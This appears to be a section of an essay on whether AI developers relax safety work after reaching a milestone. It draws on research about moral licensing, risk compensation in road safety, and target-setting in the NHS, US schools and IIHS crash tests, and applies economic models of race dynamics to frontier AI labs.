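Two field experiments tested whether a company's good deeds make its workers behave worse, and they reached opposite results. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired online workers and told some of them that the employer gave to charity. In the version published in 2021, with more than 1,500 workers, 24 percent more workers shirked their main duties when the employer gave to charity. An earlier version with more than 3,000 workers put the increase at 20 percent.

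For *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (2018), Burbano and Chiles hired online workers to make market research calls. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they could compare the calls each worker reported with the calls that came in. Workers who learned about the employer's social responsibility made 0.65 fewer false reports, out of five calls, than those who did not. Signing an honour code reduced false reports by 0.54. Neither made workers less likely to claim bonuses they hadn't earned.

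The wording may explain the difference. Burbano and Chiles point out that List and Momeni's early results were significant only when the message said the donation was made on the workers' behalf. That phrase encouraged workers to treat the gift as partly their own. In a survey by Burbano and Chiles, employees who read about a responsible employer felt a stronger obligation to be honest but were no more likely to feel that they were doing good themselves. Workers in the phone experiment who said they volunteered for charities also lied more, which would fit licensing by a person's own good deeds. But nobody had assigned them to volunteer, so they may differ from other people in many ways.

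At an AI developer, the engineers who built a set of safeguards and the executives who took credit for them would therefore be most likely to feel licensed. Other employees might become more careful because they work for a careful company.

Studies of companies can follow behaviour for years, but they are less able to show what caused it. In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) examined 49 large American companies from the Fortune 500. Companies that had taken more socially responsible actions were more likely to act irresponsibly later, especially if the chief executive tried to project a moral image. Nealon, reporting on the study for the University of California, describes roughly one harmful action for every five good ones. Nealon also mentions BP, whose chief executive had praised its safety record two years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010.

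The ratio doesn't mean that five good actions cause a bad one. A company with more factories, products and staff has more opportunities to do both good and harm. The researchers also chose companies whose chief executives received substantial press coverage, and reporters may look harder for misconduct at companies that present themselves as virtuous. A company that expects criticism might also do good in advance, as Merritt's participants did.

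Perkins, Liu and colleagues used a larger dataset of 7,412 observations in *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*. They compared each company's social performance with a target based on its own past performance and that of similar companies. Companies above the target later did less good or more harm, while those below it improved. In accompanying experiments, managers who thought their firm was doing well also thought better of themselves, which helped explain their later choices.

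Some of this pattern would appear without any licensing. Companies tend to move back towards their average after an unusually good or bad year, an effect called regression to the mean. But in the study's supplementary document, the decline after good performance was weaker at companies with many short-term investors, who tend to limit managers' freedom. That is harder to explain by regression to the mean. It fits an effect that works through managers' choices, though such companies may differ in other respects too.

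These results raise the possibility that a developer is most at risk of moral licensing when its managers believe it is ahead of its rivals on safety. The comparison might make them feel entitled to do less safety work, even if the company's own safeguards are far from adequate.

### What licensing would require in a safety team

Moral licensing could reduce later safety work only if someone with influence over that work wanted to do less of it and was holding back because of how that would look or feel. A manager who moves engineers from safety work to a product because a rival has just launched one already has a reason to do so. Licensing would contribute to that decision only if the manager would have kept the engineers on safety work had the milestone not been cleared.

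The same person would also have to see the milestone as their own moral achievement. According to the studies that Blanken and colleagues reviewed, licensing is stronger when people do good freely and without an outside reward. Many safety milestones don't fit this description. If a company must install safeguards before it can release a model, staff may see the work as part of the launch. New laws that require frameworks also make publishing one look less like a good deed.

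How demanding the milestone was may also matter. Donnelly and colleagues cite earlier research in which good acts that required no sacrifice led to licensing, while those that did require it led people to keep behaving well. They caution that researchers don't yet understand when each occurs. If that research is right, publishing a framework is more likely to lead to licensing than building safeguards is, because engineers who spent months getting filters to work would have good reason to see themselves as people who take safety seriously.

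The effect would also have to last long enough to influence later safety work. Most experiments measured the second act within minutes of the first, but a company may take months to decide on the staff and budget for its next level of safeguards. In one set of experiments, people who recalled a good deed from the past week became less willing to help others, while those who recalled a more distant one acted consistently with it. Any licensing effect could therefore fade before the important decisions, unless managers keep reminding one another of what they have achieved.

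Finally, colleagues would have to accept the reasoning. A participant in a laboratory experiment decides alone, whereas a manager who wants to postpone a safeguard may have to persuade a security team, a board or an outside reviewer. Licensing could still influence the outcome if all of them were proud of the same milestone. Records of their discussions might reveal licensing if people cited the completed work as a reason to accept a lower standard for the next model. Citing it as a reason to expect faster progress would not be a sign of licensing, because experience can make the remaining work easier.

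A developer could test for licensing among its own staff by reminding a random half of them about a milestone the company had completed, then showing everyone the same proposal to postpone a safeguard. Licensing would make the reminded group more willing to approve the delay, and consistency would make it less willing. The test would need about 334 employees to detect an effect as large as the early average of 0.31, and nearly 1,000 to detect one of 0.18.

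## Risk compensation: does feeling safer lead to more risk?

In risk compensation, people take more risk because they are, or feel, better protected, whether or not they feel proud of a good deed. A developer with new safeguards might release its next model sooner, open it to more people or let it act with less supervision. It might take these added risks while its safety team works as hard as ever on the next level.

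### Peltzman's argument about cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, and several other protective features. Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that these rules made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks.

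The argument is that people trade safety for other things they want. Driving faster saves time but raises the chance of dying. A seat belt lowers that chance at any speed, so going faster adds less risk than it did before. Just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls, drivers would be expected to go faster when the added risk falls. They won't necessarily end up in more danger than before, because the extra speed may offset only part of the seat belt's benefit. Vrolix (2006) points out in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that the theory doesn't predict how large that part will be.

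Peltzman's data on American accidents from 1947 to 1972 suggested that the rules had no effect on the overall road death rate because drivers offset the safety gain by taking more risks. Some of the harm had moved from drivers to pedestrians, who face faster cars and aren't protected by the driver's seat belt. Economists now call riskier behavior in response to safety measures the Peltzman effect.

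Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. Peltzman had inferred how drivers behaved by comparing national trends in deaths with economic and other variables. Robertson argued that data Peltzman had not considered showed that the safety standards saved lives.

*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) later compared individual vehicles, using data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, Robertson found substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile in cars that had to meet the federal standards, and estimated that about 37,000 fewer people had died. Those cars were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory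 implies they should have been in more.

In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) analysed trends over time, as Peltzman had. They found some offsetting behaviour, but the protection from the safety devices far outweighed it. Some drivers probably did respond to the rules, as Peltzman argued, but he was probably wrong that their response cancelled the benefit.

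### Calculating the offset

Suppose a safety measure cuts harm per mile by 40 percent, and people respond by driving 20 percent more. Total harm is then 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 of what it was, so it falls by 28 percent instead of 40. Harm would rise above its old level only if driving grew by more than about 67 percent, because 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67.

The traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans expressed such responses as a single number, the feedback factor *f*. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), Evans defined it as follows:

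actual change = (1 + f) × expected change

The expected change is what engineers would predict if nobody changed their behaviour. In the example, the expected change is 40 percent and the actual change is 28 percent, so *f* is −0.3, which means that people have offset 30 percent of the expected gain. An *f* of 0 means that the measure worked as expected, and an *f* of −1 means that people offset all of the gain. The measure backfires if *f* is below −1. If *f* is above 0, people become more careful as well as better protected.

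The same change in behaviour can be trivial or disastrous, depending on how strong the safety measure is. If the measure cuts harm per mile by a fraction *e* and driving grows by a fraction *g*, then f = −g(1 − e)/e.

| Cut in harm per mile | Change in total harm if driving rises 20% | f | Growth in driving that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +8% | −1.8 | 11% |
| 40% | −28% | −0.3 | 67% |
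| 90% | −88% | −0.02 | 900% |

By the same arithmetic, a developer whose filters stop 90 percent of dangerous answers could handle ten times as many requests before the harm returned to its old level. If the filters stop only 10 percent, an 11 percent increase in use would cancel the gain. This assumes that the new users are no more dangerous than the old ones and that the model hasn't become more capable.

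Nobody can yet calculate *f* for an AI developer's response to the risk of losing control of its models, because the expected change is unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

### How drivers and pedestrians responded

Seat-belt laws are the best-known test, and drivers seem to have offset very little of the laws' benefit. Evans estimated that *f* was between −0.1 and 0.2. After researchers accounted for who had started wearing belts, deaths had fallen by about as much as the effectiveness of belts would predict. On a test track, drivers chose similar speeds with and without a belt. If *f* is slightly positive, one possible reason is that fastening a belt reminds people that they might crash.

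Some critics have never accepted this. In 2007 John Adams called for Britain to repeal its seat-belt law, and the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told readers not to believe such arguments without credible evidence of compensation. Adams replied in *Risk compensation deniers* (2007) that a peer-reviewed paper had presented such evidence in 1982. But if Evans's range is even roughly right, it rules out a full offset.

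Drivers respond more to measures that improve how a car handles. In one experiment, researchers varied how quickly a car could accelerate and asked drivers to cross in front of an oncoming vehicle. The more powerful setting gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps, so *f* for the margin was about −0.74. Swedish drivers with studded tyres also took a bend faster than others, although they were still less likely to skid.

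The evidence on anti-lock brakes is especially useful because it includes random assignment. An earlier analysis of German crashes had predicted that fitting the brakes to every car would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes. When researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes, the total number of crashes hardly differed, which on its own would suggest that riskier driving had cancelled the whole benefit. Drivers with the brakes had fewer crashes of some kinds but more of others, apparently because they took less care on snow and ice. The additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes had prevented, so Evans judged that the brakes still reduced harm, but by less than expected.

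Some safety measures do seem to backfire. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but even allowing for this, pedestrians there were about twice as likely to be hit. Evans argues that the paint made pedestrians feel secure without making drivers more careful.

A study of a motorcycle helmet law in one Nigerian state may be another example of risk compensation, but the evidence is weak. Deaths rose from 5 in the two years before the law to 18 in the two years after. These numbers are very small, and better record-keeping may explain part of the increase. Evans doubted the result because it conflicted with much larger studies of helmet laws.

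The evidence for strong risk compensation is clearer in motor racing. In a 2023 Econlib article, the economist David Henderson cites a study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries, while accidents per race rose. Racing drivers have much more to gain from a little extra speed than commuters do, and AI developers may be more like racing drivers in this respect.

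### Risk homeostasis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman with his theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to stay near it. If driving feels less risky than their target, people drive less carefully until the risk they perceive returns to that level. Under this theory, safety measures bring no lasting benefit unless they also lower the level of risk people are willing to accept.

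Supporters often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, then returned to their previous level within about a year. This is good evidence that people take more care when they sense danger, but it can be explained without a fixed target. Drivers would have relaxed anyway once they learned that the new arrangement was no more dangerous than the old one.

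The theory is also hard to test. Wilde didn't explain how people set their target or how researchers could measure it. Masliah's *Risk Compensation* (2018) summarises an objection by the road safety researcher Rune Elvik that supporters can say the target was unchanged if accidents stay the same after a safety measure, and that the target fell if accidents fall. *Risk homeostasis theory*, by Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, noted that earlier research offered little support for the idea that people cancel out changes in risk by altering their behaviour, switching to another activity or avoiding the danger. It also noted that studies of the theory had sometimes reached opposite results.

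Seat belts provide more direct evidence against full risk compensation, because they saved lives even though drivers knew they were wearing them. There is good evidence that people partly offset some safety measures by taking more risks, but no good reason to assume that people, or AI developers, will always offset the whole safety gain.

### When compensation is likely

In a lecture published in 2000, the road safety researcher James Hedlund asked when people would compensate. As Masliah summarises the answer, they are unlikely to do so if any of these is true:

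- They don't notice the measure.
- It doesn't affect them, physically or mentally.
- They have no motive to change their behaviour.
- Someone else tightly controls what they do.

Few drivers will respond to a steel beam hidden inside a car door, because they don't notice it. But they can feel anti-lock brakes working, and may drive faster if they want to get somewhere sooner.

An AI developer that has just installed safeguards would usually meet all the conditions for risk compensation. Its staff know about the safeguards because they built them, and the safeguards may make its managers less worried about misuse. It has a motive to take more risk because earlier and wider releases bring in revenue and help it keep up with rivals. If its safety framework is voluntary, outsiders have little control over what it does next.

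The developer can act on this new confidence in several ways, each with different risks. If it releases models faster, it may shorten testing because it expects the filters to catch whatever the testers miss. A fault in the filters would then do more damage because there would be less other protection.

Wider access is most like driving more miles. The filters still screen every request, so the offset calculation roughly estimates how much of the safety gain remains. It is less reliable if the company moves from known business customers to anonymous users, who may be more likely to attempt something dangerous.

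Giving models more autonomy is the least justified response to filters against misuse. A filter that blocks advice on biological weapons won't stop a model from deleting a customer's files or working around a restriction. Managers who relax about autonomy because their misuse filters did well in tests are like the pedestrians who trusted the painted crossing. Vrolix describes the psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg's theory that safety falls whenever people's sense of safety grows more than their actual safety does. A developer could reduce this danger by stating which risks each safeguard covers and requiring separate evidence before expanding what models may do.

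Like Peltzman's drivers, an AI developer gets the benefit of going faster, while much of the harm from its risk-taking would fall on the public, who are in the pedestrians' position. Safeguards that protect the company from lawsuits or embarrassment could therefore encourage it to take more risks while doing little to protect anyone else.

### What a developer might do with better safety knowledge

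Economists have built formal models of this choice. The simplest has only one developer. In *Notes on risk compensation*, people outside the company do an amount *S* of safety work, and the company then chooses how capable a model to deploy, *C*. The company's expected benefit is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by what the company gains if it does:

expected benefit = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

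Here *k* is how much the company prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. More capability brings more benefit but also more danger, and safety work reduces the danger at every level of capability. The company does best by choosing C = S − k.

Suppose *k* is 1 and *S* is 2. The company chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 61 percent. If *S*, the amount of safety work, doubles to 4 and the company keeps its capability at 1, that chance rises to 78 percent. But the company now prefers a capability of 3, which lowers the chance to 47 percent. The company is better off by its own measure, even though a catastrophe has become more likely.

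This result assumes that extra capability always brings extra benefit. If capability above 3 brought no extra benefit, doubling safety work again to 8 would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 69 percent. Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. Hardly anyone flew in the first aeroplanes because they were so dangerous. Early safety improvements therefore led to more flying and more crashes. Once flying was common, airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly, and further improvements made each flight much safer.

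Risk compensation also requires that the company is holding back because of the danger. A reader commenting on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that AI developers may not be. If a company already builds the most capable model it can as quickly as it can, better safety knowledge can't make it go any faster.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe added competitors in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes their model, in which each company trades off safety against performance, and a more capable system gives it a better chance of beating its rivals. A breakthrough that everyone can use makes every level of performance safer. Risk would fall if the companies kept their performance the same. But each can now offer more performance at a given level of risk, and knows that its rivals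 can too, so competition can cancel the entire safety gain.

Risk still falls in the model in two situations. Companies may already be at a performance boundary, where doing better would cost too much, so they can't trade the safety gain for more performance. Or the gain may be so large that some of it remains after they reach the boundary. Oddly, a small safety improvement therefore does the most good among reckless companies, because cautious ones have more room to speed up.

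In the model, overall risk can increase only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the winner of the race is decided in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination very unlikely in practice. The model also omits the possibility that safety research helps companies push the performance boundary further out, which would allow some compensation even at that boundary.

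In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a less reassuring result with different assumptions. Two firms advance a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm wants to continue as long as progress raises its profits at a rate higher than the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster could end those profits. In one example, the hazard at technology level *t* is λ₀e^(κt), where λ₀ is the initial hazard and κ is its growth rate. Neither firm will go beyond the level where the hazard equals the rate of profit growth.

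Using values from that example, suppose profits grow at a rate of 0.8, κ is 0.4 and the starting hazard is 0.2. If the firms go as far as this limit, the chance of disaster along the way is about 78 percent. Now suppose safety research halves the hazard at every level. If the firms stopped at the old limit, the chance would fall to 53 percent. But their new limit is further on, where the hazard again reaches 0.8, and the longer exposure to danger raises the chance of disaster to about 83 percent. As in the single-developer model, profits can grow without limit here, so the firms never reach a boundary that would preserve some of the safety gain.

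The kind of safety progress matters as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, separate the speed at which safety knowledge advances from the hazard that firms face when their technology runs ahead of it. Firms can slow down and speed up again in this model. When the hazard is constant, permanent restraint by both firms is stable only if:

hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

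Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of firms' maximum development speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, lasting restraint requires a hazard of at least 0.5. Reducing the hazard from 0.8 to 0.4 would make lasting restraint impossible, because running ahead would no longer be dangerous enough to deter either firm. But if safety progress sped up to 0.9, the required hazard would fall to 0.1. Restraint would then be stable again, and constant racing would no longer be stable.

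In this model, if a developer learns to make its AI models safe almost as quickly as it makes them more capable, both firms have a reason to keep to that pace. They have less reason to do so if the developer only makes it less dangerous to go faster.

More safety work can also reduce risk while labs keep racing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three competing labs in a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, lowered the chance to 53.6 percent. A shared limit on speed lowered it to 4.1 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but in the model, strong competition did not cancel the whole benefit of safety work.

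None of these models describes a single company completing its own safety milestone. Most treat safety knowledge as shared, but a company's filters and security may protect only its own products. If it uses them to release models sooner, its rivals may feel pressure to catch up without similar protection. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option, and once one competitor had acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do so. The level of danger the researchers set did not by itself explain participants' choices. One company's milestone could therefore increase risk elsewhere while most of the safety gain goes to its own users.

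### Using a safety gain well

Taking more risk after a safety improvement isn't always a mistake. At the workshop where Peltzman first presented the car results, Henderson argued that faster driving benefits people by saving them time. Counting only deaths leaves out that benefit. Similarly, a developer that makes a model safer and then offers it to more people may do more good than one that keeps the improved model to itself. If-then commitments rely on this reasoning, since they let a company release a more capable model once it has suitable safeguards.

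Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much protection remains and who bears the added risk. A driver who speeds up can accept the danger to themselves, but they also endanger pedestrians, who have no say. A company therefore has a stronger case for wider access when the people exposed to the risk also benefit, and when it can withdraw access if something goes wrong. The case is much weaker if a mistake could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

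*Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes risk compensation from "crowding out", in which a company does less safety work because others are doing more. Crowding out is closer to easing off, but has a different cause. For a single developer, risk compensation and easing off would appear in different records. Release dates, customer numbers and the permissions given to models show how much risk it is taking, while staff and budgets for the next level show whether it is still doing the later safety work.

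Risk compensation can still cause a company to ease off on later safety work. A wider release needs engineers to keep the service running and handle new customers, and managers who trust the current safeguards to hold may take those engineers from the team preparing the next level.

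## Targets and pass marks: why effort gathers at the line

A company can stop at a safety milestone even if its managers don't feel proud of reaching it or protected by it. An if-then commitment works as a pass mark because the developer may release its model once the named safeguards are in place, and it gains nothing more under the commitment by improving them.

### A model of just enough effort

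Suppose the quality of a developer's safeguards equals its effort, *e*, and that effort costs e²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Passing is worth 10 to the developer, perhaps because it can then launch a product. The developer gains nothing else from quality.

If the bar is 4, passing costs 4²/2 = 8 and earns 10, for a gain of 2. An effort of 3 would cost 4.5 and earn nothing, and an effort above 4 would cost more and still earn only 10, so the developer chooses exactly 4. If the bar is 5, passing costs 12.5, which is more than the 10 it earns, so the developer makes no effort. The same is true for any bar above √20, or about 4.47.

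Suppose the developer faces the bar of 4 first and the bar of 5 afterwards. It does thorough work on the first level and none on the second, although its attitude to safety hasn't changed. This collapse isn't easing off, because a developer that had never cleared the first bar would also have refused the second, though an outsider might think success had made it complacent. Stopping at the first bar is closer to easing off. Until the developer passes, its launch depends on safety work, which may also produce tools and skills for the next level. Passing removes that reason to do the work.

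Most companies have other reasons to care about safety, such as their customers' trust. Suppose each unit of quality is also worth *v* to the developer. Without a bar, it would choose effort e = v, where the next unit costs as much as it is worth. If *v* is 3, a bar of 2 changes nothing and a bar of 5 raises effort to 5. The developer keeps trying to pass as long as (bar − v)²/2 is at most 10. When the bar exceeds about 7.47, it stops trying to pass and its effort returns to 3 rather than falling to zero.

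A pass mark therefore lowers this developer's effort only if it weakens the other reasons for taking care. If customers stop comparing safeguards and check only whether the company has passed, *v* could fall to zero. With a pass mark of 2, the developer would then cut its effort from 3 to 2.

### When good results bring harder targets

Targets can also make people hold back, because planners often base next year's target partly on this year's results. A business that does well earns more now but can expect a harder target later, a dilemma Weitzman (1980) analysed in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. Economists call this holding back the ratchet effect.

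In the simple model, suppose the bar is 3 this year and next year's bar will equal this year's result. A developer that reaches exactly 3 each year pays 4.5 a year. If it reaches 4 this year, it pays 8 both this year and next, 7 more in total, so a one-off bonus of 5 for reaching 4 wouldn't be worth taking.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise Soviet factory director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". They also cite research that found clear ratchet effects in cost targets for British health care in the 1990s. A planner can avoid the ratchet by setting the same target for everyone, whatever each has achieved before, but those already above the target then have less reason to stay there.

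Competition may reduce the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back output because they expect firms to respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested this in a laboratory labour market and found substantial ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it.

AI developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that fears a harder target can decline to set one, which a Soviet director couldn't do. The ratchet would matter more if a regulator watched what each company achieved and then required that company to maintain it.

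### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the British government published a yearly star rating for each public health organisation in England. The rating covered about 50 targets, but a few key ones counted most, and managers whose organisations did badly risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar health services without star ratings, which let Bevan and Hood compare places with and without strong pressure to pass.

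Reported waiting times in England improved substantially. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments. By spring 2004, only 5.3 percent did, even though more people were using the departments. In March 2003, hospitals in England reported almost nobody waiting over 12 months for planned admission, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

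The ambulance figures suggest that a target has little effect until missing it has consequences. From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40 percent in that time. The target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst service reached nearly 70 percent.

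Bevan and Hood also concluded from these figures that services aimed to meet the 75 percent target but not to exceed it. The pass-mark model predicts this, but results clustered around a target don't prove that anyone held back. A service that had just climbed from 40 percent may have been doing all it could.

Some of the reported improvement was not real. Investigators found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In the corrected records, the number of responses jumped at exactly eight minutes and then dropped sharply. Services also disagreed about which emergencies were life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10 percent of calls in that category, and others put more than 50 percent.

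Emergency departments had similar problems. Some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. In 2004–05 official figures showed that 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had. The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier, so patients did report an improvement.

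The targets did the most harm in work they didn't cover. A major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number is probably higher. A safety team could make the same mistake by taking engineers off unmeasured risks in order to pass an evaluation.

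Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the London School of Economics (where Bevan worked), later had no doubt that the targets worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". The comparison with the rest of the UK supports Timmins on long waits for planned admission. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations in 2002 found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three, which seems too little to explain the large gap between England and the rest of the UK.

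### Pupils near the pass line

The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, held American schools accountable for how many of their pupils reached a set level of proficiency. A school gained by moving a pupil from just below the pass mark to just above it. It gained nothing if a very weak pupil improved but still fell short, or if a pupil who would have passed anyway scored higher.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied Chicago's public schools after this law and after a similar local reform in 1996. Both times, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. The required level differed between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near whichever level applied.

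For the school, getting the weakest pupils over the pass mark took more effort than it was worth. Those pupils didn't gain from the reforms, though this doesn't mean the reforms harmed them. A developer that must pass separate tests for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control would have a similar reason to concentrate on the test it was closest to passing.

### The untested side of the car

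Crash tests allow a cleaner comparison, because engineers can examine the same car on the side its maker expected them to test and on the other side. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, introduced a demanding test in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its front. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards.

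IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. One would have earned a good rating on the passenger side, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger side than on the driver side, and the door opened.

The RAV4 and one other SUV both did well when the engineers ran an older test on the passenger's side, in which 40 percent of the front hits the barrier. Countries that drive on the left run this older test on that side, so companies that sell the same model worldwide have to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the newer test, and only on the driver's side. The RAV4's poor result in the newer test is therefore hard to blame on a general neglect of passengers.

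The companies weren't necessarily behaving badly. IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. Nothing in the results suggests that they weakened the passenger side. The pass mark helped drivers, but many passengers didn't get the same improvement.

IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that none of the 13 cars in the first group had the serious structural weaknesses of the earlier SUVs. Some may have been strong on both sides all along, but many had improved passenger airbags apparently designed for the new test. Progress was uneven, and AutoTrader.ca's *IIHS puts eight midsize SUVs to passenger side test* (2018) quoted IIHS's chief research officer on "serious deficiencies"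 in some models. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round.

Cars that do well in these tests also seem to protect people better on the road. IIHS (2025) reports that drivers of cars with a good rating in the original side test were 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For the older frontal test, the reduction was 46 percent in head-on crashes between similar vehicles. For the driver-side test from 2012, it was 12 percent across all frontal crashes. Better-rated cars may differ in other ways too, but the companies evidently improved protection in real crashes as well as test results.

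### Bars that rise on a known schedule

Once every company passes a test, the test no longer gives any of them a reason to improve. In 2022 IIHS added a back-seat dummy to its older frontal crash test. All 15 small SUVs tested had good ratings in the original version, but in the new one only two were rated good and nine were rated poor (IIHS, *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*, 2022). Companies had fitted better belts and airbags in the front but often not in the back, so in newer cars a belted person in the rear was 46 percent more likely to suffer a fatal injury than one in the front.

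IIHS then tightened the requirements for its two awards, Top Safety Pick and the more demanding Top Safety Pick+, each year. The figures come from IIHS (2025) and IIHS (2026).

| Award year | Back-seat test result needed for Top Safety Pick | Needed for Top Safety Pick+ | Winners by March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None (a good rating in the old test was enough) | Acceptable or good | 71 |
| 2025 | Acceptable | Good | 48 |
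| 2026 | Good | Good | 63 |

The number of IIHS award winners fell by about a third in 2025, then mostly recovered in 2026, even though IIHS had again raised the back-seat requirement and toughened its rules on crash prevention. Companies kept improving after clearing one level because they knew another was coming and what it would measure. But no minivan won an award in 2025 or 2026. Meeting the requirements may be too expensive for minivan makers, or the makers may take longer to redesign these models.

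Advance notice matters because a new car takes years to design. IIHS's *Few midsize cars excel in updated side crash test* explains that when IIHS introduced a tougher side test, it announced that its awards would require the test from 2023. The new test used a heavier barrier and a higher speed, which meant 82 percent more crash energy. Some companies had already done more than the original test required. IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* reports that all 18 midsize SUVs had good ratings in the original test, and most also did well in the new one.

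A schedule can also demand too much. No Child Left Behind required every pupil to be proficient by 2013–14. AEI's *Grading the No Child Left Behind Waivers* recounts that pressure grew on the federal government to change the law as the deadline approached. Goal-setting researchers find that individuals tend to lose commitment to goals they think are out of reach. People who can't meet a target may go further and put their effort into getting it removed.

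Before IIHS tightened its awards, it could point to two SUVs that already protected back-seat passengers well. If RAND is right that nobody can currently withstand the most capable attackers, no developer provides a similar example for the highest levels of AI security. A schedule for those levels would need intermediate steps that at least one developer could already meet.

### Unannounced measures

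Keeping people from knowing exactly what will be tested can also discourage them from doing just enough to pass. In the pass-mark model, suppose a car company wins 10 if it reaches 3 on whichever side engineers test, and reaching 3 costs 4.5 per side. If the engineers always test the driver's side, the company strengthens only that side. If they choose a side at random after the car is built, strengthening one side gives the company an even chance of passing, for an average gain of 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. Strengthening both guarantees a pass and gains 10 − 9 = 1, so a single crash test is enough to make the company strengthen both sides.

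Random testing can also backfire. If the pass mark is 4, strengthening both sides costs 16, which is more than the reward for passing, and strengthening one side costs 8 for an average reward of only 5, so the company strengthens neither side. With an announced test, the company would at least have protected the driver.

Bevan and Hood recommend that assessors publish how they choose their measures, but keep some details secret until after the assessment, when they should publish the measures too. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are without knowing which ones are switched on or what speed triggers them. They also recommend random visits, since a visitor may notice problems that don't show up in reported data.

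There is better evidence that unexpected checks reveal neglect than that they prevent it. The auditors' spot checks in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 of 41 hospital organisations, and the 2016 crash tests revealed weak passenger sides, but neither compared organisations that expected random checks with similar ones that didn't. An outside evaluator of AI developers could keep part of its test set private and vary which risks it examines. Developers would then have less reason to prepare only for the published questions, if they believed the hidden tests would affect whether they could launch.

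### A duty with no pass mark

British safety law includes a rule that sets no fixed line. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to workers and others "so far as reasonably practicable", according to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Specialists usually call the rule ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

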